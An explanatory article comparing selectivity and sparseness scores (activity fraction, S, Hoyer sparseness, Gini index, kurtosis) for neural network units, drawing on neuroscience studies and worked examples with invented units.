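# Selectivity and sparseness scores for neural network units, and where they disagree

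## What a selectivity score summarises

A selectivity score is a single number that describes how narrowly one part of a neural network responds, that is, whether it responds to almost everything, to a handful of inputs, or to only one kind of input. Researchers use these scores to look for parts of a network whose meaning a person can state ("responds to butterflies"), and to compare layers, networks and training methods. Many of the scores come from neuroscientists, who had long computed similar numbers for brain cells. No score has become standard, and the choice of score can change the result. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found units in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, that look almost perfectly selective on two common scores and poorly selective on others.

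### Units, activations and zeros

A neuron, the basic element of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. Selectivity scores also apply to units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any function that turns an input into one number. This includes a single neuron, one channel of an image network, a weighted combination of neurons, and a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active components out of many. Larger components, such as the attention heads of a language model, are not units under this definition because they output a list of numbers.

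A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, each of which moves four pixels at a time. Each filter produces a grid of activations per image, called a feature map. This grid must be reduced to one number before any score can be computed, so the score depends on how that is done. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) average over the grid in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, where "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole feature map. Another option is to take the largest value, which can give a very different result. Suppose one 10-by-10 map has a 50 in one position and zeros everywhere else, while another has 0.5 in all hundred positions. Both maps average 0.5, but their maxima are 50 and 0.5.

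Many networks use the rectifier, max(0, x), as their fixed function. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, argued for it partly on biological grounds. An estimated 1 to 4 percent of the brain's neurons are active at any one time, whereas the older sigmoid function leaves every neuron of a freshly initialised network at about half its maximum. With rectifiers, around half of the hidden outputs are exactly zero after random initialisation. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) puts the share at roughly 50 to 95 percent in practice. Gale and colleagues found that one AlexNet unit that responds strongly to many pictures of monarch butterflies had an activation of exactly zero for 596,734 images, about 83 percent of those they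 tested.

These zeros make any score harder to interpret. They pull averages down, so a score that compares averages may mostly reflect how often the unit outputs zero. Some of them also occur without training, so if half of a unit's activations are zero before training starts, some sparseness is not evidence that the unit has learned anything in particular. The softplus function, a smooth version of the rectifier, never reaches zero, although a unit that uses it may behave almost the same as a rectified unit.

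### The response matrix

A response matrix records the activation of every unit in a network for every image in a test set, with one row per image and one column per unit. The same kind of matrix can be recorded from a brain. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) describes one containing the responses of 674 neurons to 806 pictures, recorded from two monkeys in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. A network's matrix is usually far bigger. Gale and colleagues recorded responses to 721,536 photographs, and since AlexNet's first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, the complete matrix for that layer would have almost three billion entries.

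A selectivity score summarises one column of the activation matrix, which holds one unit's responses across inputs, as a single number. The same calculation along a row describes how many units respond to one input, a different property called population sparseness. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* (Pehlevan and Sompolinsky, 2014) uses "selectivity" for one neuron's responses across stimuli and "sparseness" for a population's response to one stimulus. Others use "sparseness" for both.

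Researchers choose the inputs, and a different mix of images can give the same unit a different score. Gale and colleagues, for example, started from about 1.3 million photographs and kept only those that AlexNet had classified correctly. A unit that responds to every picture of one class and to no others will respond to a tenth of a test set with ten equally sized classes, but to a thousandth of a set with a thousand. A score therefore describes a unit on a particular set of inputs, and comparisons between papers that used different sets need some care.

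A person supplies the class label of each image ("lamp", "monarch butterfly") as a column separate from the matrix, and only some of the scores use it.

### Why neuroscientists wanted such numbers

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire most for an edge at one particular angle and less as the angle moves away from it. Physiologists call this tuning, and it is easy to describe by its width in degrees because angles lie along a scale. Faces, trees and plates of food have no natural order, so tuning to them has no such width. A score that needs only a list of responses works in both cases, and *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* gives this as the reason for the selectivity measure it applies to recordings from mice.

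Theories of memory gave another reason to measure sparseness. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) wrote that the brain might represent an object with a single highly selective cell, with all the neurons, or with a small group of them, which is called sparse coding. How sparse the code is helps determine how many memories a network can store, so Rolls and Tovee wanted a measure that theorists could use directly in their equations.

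Rolls and Tovee recorded from face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques, each of which responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best picture of anything else. They showed the neurons 23 faces and 45 other images. On a measure that reaches 1 when a neuron fires equally for every picture, the neurons averaged 0.65, which Rolls and Tovee read as a rather distributed representation. The average fell to 0.33 after they subtracted spontaneous firing, the activity a neuron shows before any picture appears. Either way, a face-selective neuron may still respond to a good part of the picture set.

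The most heated argument was about the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds to one complex thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin introduced the term in a joke he told in a 1969 lecture. In the joke, a surgeon removes the cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother, then moves on to grandmothers. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea, which he called "gnostic units".

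Decades later, researchers recording from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients found a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to Aniston next to Brad Pitt. Barwich points out that the researchers described their findings as sparse coding and explicitly not as grandmother cells. Opinion on grandmother cells remained split. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy (2013), who supports the idea, lists Horace Barlow and Jeffrey Bowers as supporters and David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga as opponents.

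Part of the trouble is that, as Barwich notes, it was never clear whether a grandmother cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers in general. For artificial networks, Gale and colleagues, who include Bowers, use a definition that anyone can check against a response matrix. They call a unit localist for a class if every member of the class activates it more than any input outside the class does. Bowers and other colleagues had earlier reported many such units, for particular letters and words, in small recurrent networks that had to hold several words in short-term memory. Gale and colleagues found none in the hidden layers of AlexNet.

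An experimenter can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, and a picture that was not shown might also have driven the neuron. In a network, the experimenter can record every unit's response to the entire training set.

### Three questions under one name

"How selective is this unit?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement between scores comes from running them together.

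One meaning of selectivity is concentration, the degree to which a unit's response falls on few inputs. Measuring it requires only the unit's own column of activations, sorted from largest to smallest to show how quickly they drop. Labels don't affect it, so a unit that responds to five unrelated pictures is exactly as concentrated as one that responds equally strongly to five pictures of the same bird.

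Selectivity can also mean class preference, which is whether a unit's mean response is higher for one class than for the rest. Measuring this requires labels, because the calculation groups the rows by class and averages within each group. The index that Morcos and colleagues adapted from systems neuroscience does this, comparing the highest class mean with the mean across all the other classes. Averaging discards the spread within a class. A class mean of 5 can come from a hundred images that each produce a 5, or from five images that each produce a 100 and ninety-five that produce nothing. Morcos and colleagues also caution that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low value on their index, so a low value does not show that the unit is uninformative.

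The remaining meaning is detection, or how well someone could use the unit to tell whether an image belongs to the class. The test is to choose a threshold, treat every activation above it as a prediction that the class is present, and count the errors. These are misses, where a class member falls below the threshold, and false alarms, where an image from outside the class lands above it. The unit is a perfect detector if some threshold separates every class member from every other image, even if the two groups of activations lie very close together.

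Gale and colleagues concede that how few mistakes a unit must make to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. Under the strictest definition, a detector makes no mistakes. Under a looser one, it must have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some single threshold. The looser standard is a reasonable minimum, because a unit that fails it will, at every threshold, either miss at least half of the class or be wrong at least half the time when it signals that the class is present.

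Papers do not always separate these meanings. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) evaluates the "stimulus selectivity" of AlexNet's units with both a category selectivity index, which captures class preference, and a sparseness measure, which captures concentration. Using both is sensible, but a claim about what selective units do then needs to specify which of the two it refers to.

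### Five units to rank by eye

Five invented units illustrate the differences. On a test set of 1,000 images, with 100 in each of ten classes, they respond as follows.

| Unit | Response | Images with a response above zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to every image of class 1, 0 to everything else | 100 |
| B | 10 to five images of class 1, 0 to everything else | 5 |
| C | 11 to every image of class 1, 10 to everything else | 1,000 |
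| D | 10 to every image of classes 1 and 2, 0 to everything else | 200 |
| E | 10 to five images from five different classes, 0 to everything else | 5 |

A, B and C follow cases that Gale and colleagues drew, although their version of B responds to only one image. A is the textbook grandmother cell. B responds to only 5 of the 100 members of its class and to nothing outside it.

The columns for units B and E contain the same thousand numbers, five tens and 995 zeros, in a different order. Any score that ignores labels is therefore the same for both units, even though they respond to different inputs.

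How selective D appears depends on the labels. Suppose classes 1 and 2 are two breeds of dog, and D responds to every dog in the set and to nothing else. If the two breeds were merged into one class, D would be perfectly selective for it. With the breeds as separate classes, half of the images that activate D are in the wrong class.

C responds strongly to everything, yet a threshold of 10.5 picks out class 1 without error. The next layer could cancel the constant 10 with its bias, leaving a unit that gives 1 to class 1 and 0 to everything else, which is A on a smaller scale. But random noise of about one unit of activation would blur C's classes together and would hardly matter to A. Rolls and Tovee had to make the same decision about whether to subtract a baseline, in their case spontaneous firing. They computed the measure both ways and gave more weight to the version without subtraction,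 arguing that in models of neuronal networks the absolute firing rate is what reaches the next cell.

Most people ranking the five units by eye, from most to least selective, would probably put A near the top. C is harder to place. Someone who wants a detector for class 1 has to rank it level with A, at least when there is no noise, but someone who cares how few inputs drive a unit will rank C last, and B and E ahead of A.

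## How concentrated a unit's responses are: activity fraction, Hoyer sparseness and the Gini index

Neuroscientists often use the activity fraction to measure how concentrated a unit's responses are. Hoyer sparseness comes from signal processing, and the Gini index comes from the study of incomes. For non-negative responses, the activity fraction and Hoyer sparseness measure the same property on different scales. The Gini index measures concentration differently and can rank two units in the opposite order.

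### The activity fraction

Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls developed the activity fraction around 1990, in theoretical work on how many memories a network of neurons can store. If r₁ to rₙ are a unit's responses to n inputs, the activity fraction is the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares:

a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

Unit A has a response of 10 to each of 100 images and 0 to the other 900. Its mean response is 1, and its mean squared response is 100 × 100 / 1,000, or 10. The activity fraction a is the square of the mean divided by the mean square, 1 / 10 = 0.1, which is also the share of images the unit responds to. The two are equal for any on-off unit, because if a unit gives the same response h to a share f of the inputs and zero to the rest, its mean is fh and its mean square is fh², so a = (fh)² / (fh²) = f, whatever the value of h. For a unit with graded responses,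 an activity fraction of 0.3 means only that the responses are as uneven as those of an on-off unit that is active for 30 percent of inputs.

The formula has a second form that is often easier to think with. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so with mean m and standard deviation σ

a = m² / (m² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is σ divided by m. The activity fraction therefore depends on nothing except how large the spread of the responses is relative to their average. Two units with very different response patterns get the same value if that ratio is the same.

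An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so this form gives a neuron with exponentially distributed firing rates an activity fraction of one half, whatever its mean rate. Such neurons seem to be common. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites earlier recordings with roughly exponential spike counts in both the primary visual cortex (V1) and the inferotemporal cortex.

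Suppose the weighted sum entering a rectified unit varies across images along a normal curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s. The rectifier sets the negative half of the sums to zero, so the mean output is s/√(2π), the mean squared output is s²/2, and the activity fraction a is 1/π, or about 0.32. This result requires no assumption about what the unit has learned, which suggests that an activity fraction of about 0.3 in a trained rectified unit is weak evidence of selectivity. The value is only a rough guide, because the sums in a real untrained unit need not centre on zero.

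The lowest value that the activity fraction can take is 1/n, for a unit that responds to a single input. With 1,000 inputs this floor is 0.001 and hardly matters. With five inputs it is 0.2, so even a perfectly selective neuron looks as if it responds to a fifth of everything. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, removed the floor and turned the scale the other way up:

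S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every input and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Both a and S are called "sparseness" in the literature. Rolls and Tovee use the term for a, so a value of 0.65 in their paper describes a broadly responding neuron, while an S of 0.65 would describe a fairly selective one. S decreases linearly with a, so averages can be converted in the same way as single values. Their average a of 0.65 without subtracting spontaneous firing converts to an S of 0.36, and their average of 0.33 with subtraction converts to 0.68.

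An equation of the same form gives population sparseness, as Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) point out.

Negative responses can push a and S outside their usual ranges. Many artificial units have negative activations, and firing rates can become negative when a baseline is subtracted. For example, if a unit gives +1 to half of the images and −1 to the other half, its mean is zero, so a is zero and S is slightly above 1. Rolls and Tovee set every negative response to zero, which gives this unit an activity fraction of 0.5. They noted that this clipping is unsuitable when a neuron fires below its spontaneous rate for some stimuli, and suggested measuring each response from the lowest one in that case. That also gives 0.5 here. A third variant uses the absolute value of each response, which raises the activity fraction to 1, the least selective value possible. The variants measure different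 properties of the unit, so a paper that scores units with negative activations needs to name the one it used.

### What neuroscientists found with it

Rolls and Tovee had full data on 14 neurons in two monkeys. One neuron had a spontaneous rate of 20 spikes per second. Faces raised its rate by 27 spikes per second on average, and non-face pictures lowered it by about 3. Its activity fraction was 0.58 over all 68 pictures, 0.66 over the faces alone and 0.81 over the non-faces alone. Subtracting the spontaneous rate and setting negative values to zero reduced these to 0.49, 0.55 and 0.21.

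For the non-face pictures, the score fell from 0.81, which would mean that the neuron responds almost equally to all of them, to 0.21, which would mean that it is highly selective among them. In fact it hardly responded to any of them. The raw rates were all near 20, so subtracting 20 and clipping left a few small positive values among many zeros. Because the score doesn't depend on the overall size of the responses, these small values score like strong responses. The average over the 14 neurons for non-face pictures was 0.35 after subtraction, close to the 0.32 that random scatter around a baseline would give. This does not prove that the remaining values were noise, but a separate analysis also suggests it. Rolls and Tovee estimated that a neuron's firing rate carried 0.39 bits of information about which of 20 faces the monkey was looking at, and only 0.07 bits about which of 20 non-faces.

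For the faces alone, the averages were 0.82 before subtraction and 0.60 after it. Rolls and Tovee concluded that these neurons form a distributed code within the class of faces, with each neuron active for roughly half of the set. That seems right, and it is consistent with a check on 20 of the faces, where the 14 neurons and a larger sample of 25 both averaged 0.83. The individual neurons varied a good deal, but it is hard to say exactly how much because the paper gives the standard deviation of the main average as 0.16 in one place and 0.22 in another.

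The type of memory network that Treves and Rolls analysed can store and recall roughly kC / (a ln(1/a)) patterns, where a is the activity fraction, C is the number of modifiable connections per neuron and k is about 0.2 to 0.3. With 10,000 connections and k at 0.25, an activity fraction of 0.33 allows about 7,000 patterns and one of 0.02 allows about 32,000. Rolls and Tovee cite recordings from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, with activity fractions between 0.01 and 0.04. They suggest that sensory areas use a broad code because it helps distinguish similar things, and that memory areas use a sparse one because it allows more memories to be stored.

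Even a small change to the picture set can affect the score. *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli* (Rolls, Treves and colleagues, 1997) reports an average of 0.68 over 65 pictures, with the same number of faces and three fewer non-faces. Removing inputs that barely drive a neuron should raise its activity fraction, and the difference is in that direction, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

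Vinje and Gallant applied S to 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Each V1 neuron responds mainly to a small patch of the visual field, its classical receptive field. They showed short films that imitated what a patch of retina receives as the eyes jump around a photograph, and counted each frame as one input. S averaged 41 percent when the film covered only the classical receptive field, and 52, 61 and 62 percent when the film was two, three and four times as wide. In one neuron, S rose from 16 to 53 percent. When the area around the receptive field significantly affected the response to a frame, it reduced the response about 4.5 times as often as it increased it.

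The controls matter because S can rise for uninteresting reasons. A small film has a sharp edge near the receptive field, and that edge is itself a stimulus. When Vinje and Gallant added a white ring at the same position to the largest films, S went up by about 8 percent in 12 neurons. The edge therefore inflates S for the small films, if anything, and the real effect of the surroundings is probably somewhat larger than the measured one. Films of random gratings gave about the same values as natural ones in 22 neurons, so high S was not specific to natural scenes. A follow-up with the same range of stimulus sizes, *Natural Stimulation of the Nonclassical Receptive Field Increases Information Transmission Efficiency* (Vinje and Gallant, 2002), examined how the surroundings affect the information that a neuron transmits.

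The length of time over which responses are averaged also affects S. V1 neurons fire strongly just after the eye lands on something new and then quieten down, so frames of 13.8 milliseconds contain a few large values and many small ones. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each fixation, S dropped from 41 to 23 percent for the smallest films and from 62 to 45 percent for the largest, though it still increased with film size. The 62 percent in V1 comes from 13.8-millisecond frames, while the 36 percent that follows from Rolls and Tovee's raw firing rates comes from averages over half a second, so the difference doesn't show that V1 neurons are far more selective than face neurons. With the fixation averages, the figures are 45 and 36 percent, and the stimuli and the choice of neurons still differ.

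### Narrow tuning or little tolerance

A unit can have a high S because it responds only to a very specific pattern, or because it responds to a simple pattern only at one position and size. A unit that responds to the same thing despite changes in position or size has what vision scientists call tolerance, or invariance, which lowers S.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images contain a certain pattern, which appears at ten different positions, with ten images for each. A unit that responds to the pattern at only one position is active for 10 images and has an S of 0.99. A unit that responds to the pattern at any of the positions is active for 100 images and has an S of 0.90. A third unit responds at only one position, but to any of ten different patterns, each of which appears there in ten images. It is also active for 100 images and has an S of 0.90. Most people would call the second unit more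 selective than the third, because it responds to one pattern rather than ten, but S is the same for both. S is highest for the first unit, which stops responding when the pattern moves.

Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, compared neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The IT neurons were more selective for conjunctions of visual features and more tolerant of changes in position and size. Yet average sparseness for natural images was closely matched in the two areas, and the average neuron in each fired at more than half its peak rate for about 10 percent of the images. Within each area, sparseness increased with conjunction selectivity and decreased with tolerance.

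Rust and DiCarlo attribute this to two operations that the visual system combines. One resembles a logical "and" (respond if these features occur together) and makes responses rarer. The other resembles an "or" (respond if the object is here, or there, or larger) and makes them more common. If the two effects grow equally, sparseness stays constant. Measuring only sparseness would therefore have shown no difference between V4 and IT, although both properties that matter for recognising objects had changed. *Dual-feature selectivity* also cites studies in which sparseness did not increase from V1 to V4.

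Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues report in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* that single neurons with greater object selectivity tend to have less tolerance. One neuron in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* had sparse responses to a varied set of images and was also sharply tuned to size, position and orientation, while another responded broadly to the images and to changes in all three properties. In the same study, neurons that were sparse on one set of images tended to be sparse on others, and this correlation remained after the researchers subtracted the spontaneous firing rate (r = 0.78 between the main set and the sparsest series of gradually changing images). Subtraction greatly changed the scores of Rolls and Tovee's neurons, but it may affect comparisons between neurons less.

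Tolerance also lowers S in convolutional networks. Each position in a feature map corresponds to a neuron tied to one place in the image. Taking the maximum over the map produces a unit that tolerates changes in position, and S falls even though the filter is unchanged. If one layer is scored by position and another by its maximum, a drop in average S between them could therefore come entirely from the pooling.

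A unit can also carry information through the images that silence it. Rolls and colleagues found that the amount of information a neuron's response gave about a picture depended on how far the response was above or below the neuron's average. *Dual-feature selectivity* describes neurons in the visual cortex that have both a preferred and an anti-preferred feature. In an extreme case, a reversed unit A would give 0 to every image of class 1 and 10 to every other image. The next layer could identify class 1 perfectly by giving this unit a negative weight. But the unit's activity fraction would be 0.9 and its S would be 0.10, close to the bottom of the scale.

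### Hoyer sparseness

Patrik Hoyer needed a sparseness score for a different purpose. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004) he worked on a method that approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones, and he wanted to fix in advance how sparse the columns or rows of the smaller tables should be. That called for a scale with a definite top and bottom. He built it from two ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers, the sum of the absolute values and the square root of the sum of squares:

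Hoyer = (√n − Σ|rᵢ| / √(Σrᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

If only one response differs from zero, the ratio of the two sizes is 1 and the score is 1. If all n responses are equal, the ratio is √n and the score is 0.

For non-negative responses the formula contains nothing new. With m for the mean response and q for the mean squared response, the sum is nm and the root of the sum of squares is √(nq). Their ratio is √n × m/√q, and since a is m²/q, this is √n × √a. Putting that into Hoyer's formula and dividing top and bottom by √n gives

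Hoyer = (1 − √a) / (1 − 1/√n)

S and Hoyer sparseness both decrease as a increases, so they rank any set of non-negative units identically on the same inputs. Because this agreement follows from their definitions, it is not evidence that a result is robust. If some activations are negative, the two scores are guaranteed to give the same ranking only when the activity fraction is computed from absolute values.

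S and Hoyer differ in value because Hoyer uses the square root of a. Dividing one formula by the other gives S / Hoyer = (1 + √a) / (1 + 1/√n), so S is always at least as large as Hoyer, and nearly twice as large for units that respond broadly. On 1,000 images, an on-off unit with a Hoyer value of 0.5 is active for about 27 percent of them, while one with an S of 0.5 is active for about half.

S and Hoyer sparseness rank individual units identically, but researchers usually compare layers by their average scores, and the two averages can rank layers differently. Say one layer has two on-off units, active for 10 and 640 of 1,000 images, and another has two that are active for 250 each. Average S is 0.68 in the first layer and 0.75 in the second, while average Hoyer sparseness is 0.57 in the first and 0.52 in the second. The square root in Hoyer sparseness stretches the scale at the sparse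 end, so one very sparse unit raises a Hoyer average more than it raises an S average.

### The Gini index

The statistician Corrado Gini devised his index to measure income inequality. Here, inputs replace people and a unit's responses replace their incomes. The Lorenz curve orders the inputs from smallest response to largest and plots their cumulative share of the unit's total response against the cumulative share of inputs. If all responses are equal, the bottom half of the inputs has half of the total, and the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the responses, the further the curve sags below the diagonal. The Gini index is the area between the diagonal and the curve, doubled so that it can approach 1.

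For unit A, the bottom 900 images have a total response of zero, so the curve stays at zero for the first 90 percent of the images, then rises in a straight line to 1. The region under it is a triangle with base 0.1 and height 1, so its area is 0.05. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the difference is 0.45, and the Gini index is twice that, 0.90. Any on-off unit that is active for a share f of the inputs has a Gini index of 1 − f.

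With the sorted responses written as r₍₁₎ ≤ r₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎, the general formula is

G = 2 Σ k r₍ₖ₎ / (n Σ r₍ₖ₎) − (n + 1)/n

where k is the position in the sorted list. G is 0 for equal responses and 1 − 1/n when one input has the entire response. The formula assumes that no response is negative, and people who apply it to signals with both signs usually take absolute values first.

The Gini index can also be defined as the average absolute difference between a unit's responses to two inputs drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the mean response. Squaring the difference before averaging, and dividing by twice the squared mean instead, gives CV², which determines the activity fraction. Because of the squaring, the activity fraction depends far more on a few very large responses than the Gini index does, and less on the many small ones.

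In work on classifiers, "Gini" often means 2 × AUC − 1, which requires class labels. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher response than a randomly chosen input from outside it, with ties counting as half. Both Gini indices are areas between a curve and a diagonal, but the curves are different. Unit C, which gives 11 to class 1 and 10 to everything else, has a classifier Gini of 1 because every image in class 1 gets a higher response than every other image. Its Lorenz-curve Gini is 0.009. Unit B has a classifier Gini of 0.05, since 95 of the 100 images in its class get the same zero as everything else, and its Lorenz-curve Gini is 0.995. A paper that gives a "Gini coefficient" for units without the formula could be reporting either index.

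### Six criteria for a sparseness measure

Niall Hurley and Scott Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2009) sets out six properties that a sparseness measure should have and tests the common measures against them. Several of the properties' names come from thinking of the numbers as incomes.

- Robin Hood: taking from a large value and giving to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers the score.
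- Scaling: multiplying all values by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Rising tide: adding the same positive amount to every value lowers the score, unless the values were all equal.
- Cloning: making an exact copy of the whole list and joining it to the original leaves the score unchanged.
- Bill Gates: once one value is large enough, making it larger still raises the score.
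- Babies: adding zeros to the list raises the score, as newborns without an income make a population less equal.

Only two of the measures that Hurley and Rickard examined meet all six criteria: the Gini index and the pq-mean, a family of ratios of averages. For non-negative values and exponents 1 and 2, the pq-mean is −√a, so the activity fraction also meets all six if low values are read as sparse. The table gives the results for non-negative responses and includes the simplest score, the share of inputs to which the unit gives exactly zero.

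| Criterion | 1 − a | S | Hoyer | Gini | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scaling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising tide | yes | yes | yes | yes | only if there were zeros |
| Cloning | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bill Gates | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Babies | yes | yes, below 1 | yes, below 1 | yes | yes |

S and Hoyer sparseness are not invariant to cloning, meaning they change when the whole test set is duplicated, because both correct for the number of inputs n. An on-off unit that is active for 2 of 20 images has an S of 0.95 and a Hoyer sparseness of 0.88. If the test set grows to 1,000 images and the unit is still active for a tenth of them, S falls to 0.90 and Hoyer sparseness to 0.71, while the Gini index is 0.90 in both cases. The effect on S is negligible beyond a few hundred inputs, but Hoyer's correction uses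 1/√n, which shrinks slowly and is still about 3 percent at 1,000 inputs.

No correction can make a score give 1 to every unit that responds to a single input, whatever the size of the test set, and still meet both the cloning and Robin Hood criteria. Suppose a score did, and take a unit that responds to one input out of five. Cloning its list of responses gives a unit that responds equally to two inputs out of ten, which must also score 1 by the cloning criterion. But a unit that responds to one input out of ten scores 1 too, and moving half of its response to another input gives the same two-input unit. The Robin Hood criterion requires that move to lower the score, so the two units can't both score 1. A researcher therefore has to give up either the fixed maximum or exact comparability between test sets of different sizes. With large test sets, the fixed maximum matters little.

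Other measures do much worse. The sum of absolute responses, where a lower sum means sparser, is a common penalty for training sparse networks, but it meets only the rising-tide criterion. The sum doubles when all the activations double, and it doesn't change when some of the response moves from a strongly driven input to a weakly driven one.

It is less clear whether all six criteria suit neural network units. Scaling clearly does. In a network of rectifiers, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 scales its activations by 10 without changing what the network computes, so the unit's score should not change either. Rising tide is doubtful, because the next layer can cancel an added constant, as it can for unit C. If C should therefore rank level with A, the score needs to ignore added constants, as excess kurtosis does. Hurley and Rickard's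 comparison shows which measures behave like measures of inequality, but not whether inequality of raw activations is the right thing to measure in a unit.

The babies criterion also has a drawback, because adding images that do not activate a unit raises its sparseness. If a unit responds equally to 100 images in a test set of 1,000, adding 9,000 images that do not activate it raises its Gini index from 0.90 to 0.99.

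### Scores for the five units

| Unit | Activity fraction a | S | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 to all 100 images of class 1 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| B: 10 to five images of class 1 | 0.005 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| C: 11 to class 1, 10 to the rest | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| D: 10 to all images of classes 1 and 2 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| E: 10 to five images from five classes | 0.005 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

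All the scores put B and E first, then A, then D, with C far behind. Unit A could not score higher, because its class makes up a tenth of the test set. On a test set with two equal classes, a perfect on-off detector for one of them would have an S of 0.50 and a Hoyer sparseness of 0.30. With a thousand equal classes and a large test set, S would be 0.999 and Hoyer sparseness about 0.97. A fixed cut-off, such as "selective means above 0.8", would therefore pick out different kinds of unit depending on how many classes the test set has.

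The scores agree in the table partly because four of the five units are on-off units, for which every score is a function of the share of active inputs. The scores can disagree when responses are graded. For example, one unit might give 10 to 200 images and 0 to the other 800, while a second gives 100 to ten images and 1 to the other 990. The first is more concentrated by the Gini index (0.80 versus 0.49), but the second is more concentrated by S (0.96 versus 0.80) and Hoyer sparseness (0.83 versus 0.57).

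The difference comes from the 990 weak responses. They add up to 990 and the ten strong responses add up to 1,000, so nearly half of the second unit's total response comes from images it barely responds to. The Gini index depends on each image's share of that total. The activity fraction squares the responses, so the ten strong images contribute 100,000 to the sum of squares and the weak ones contribute 990. The Gini index is more relevant if the next layer adds up activations over many images or many similar units, because the weak responses then matter. S is more relevant if the concern is whether the unit stands out on a few images.

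The table below shows how quickly the scores diverge as the weak response changes. In each row, the unit's response is 100 to ten of 1,000 images and the constant in the first column to the other 990.

| Response to the other 990 images | S | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Adding a constant of 1 percent of the peak to every activation halves the Gini index but barely changes S. At 10 percent, all the scores drop sharply, though the unit still responds ten times as strongly to the same ten images as to the others. Softplus units never reach zero, so the Gini index could differ greatly between a softplus network and a rectified one even when their units behave almost identically. Setting activations below, for example, 1 percent of the unit's maximum to zero before scoring would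 remove most of the difference, but the threshold is one more arbitrary choice to report.

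## Kurtosis and heavy-tailed responses

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a unit's variation comes from rare responses far from its average. Neuroscientists took it from statistics to score single neurons, and researchers now also apply it to other lists of numbers inside language models. Adding a positive constant to every response lowers a unit's S, Hoyer sparseness and Gini index but leaves its excess kurtosis unchanged.

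### The formula

With m for the mean of a unit's n responses and σ for their standard deviation, excess kurtosis is

K = (Σ(rᵢ − m)⁴ / n) / σ⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives extreme values most of the weight. A response three standard deviations from the mean adds 81 times as much to the sum as a response one standard deviation away. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3 before the subtraction, so its K is 0. K is positive for heavy-tailed distributions, in which values far from the mean are more common than under a normal curve. The exponential distribution has a K of 6, and a flat distribution has a K of −1.2. Some papers leave out the subtraction and still call the result kurtosis, so a reported value of 3 can mean tails like a normal curve's in one paper and heavy tails in another.

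For an on-off unit that gives h to a share p of the inputs and 0 to the rest, the mean is ph. The active inputs lie (1 − p)h above the mean, and the others lie ph below it. The variance is then p(1 − p)h², and the mean fourth power of the distances is p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p))h⁴. Dividing the fourth power by the square of the variance removes h and leaves 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. Subtracting the other 3 gives

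K = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

| Unit | Activity fraction a | Excess kurtosis K |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 to all 100 images of class 1 | 0.100 | 5.1 |
| B: 10 to five images of class 1 | 0.005 | 195 |
| C: 11 to class 1, 10 to the rest | 0.999 | 5.1 |
| D: 10 to all images of classes 1 and 2 | 0.200 | 0.25 |
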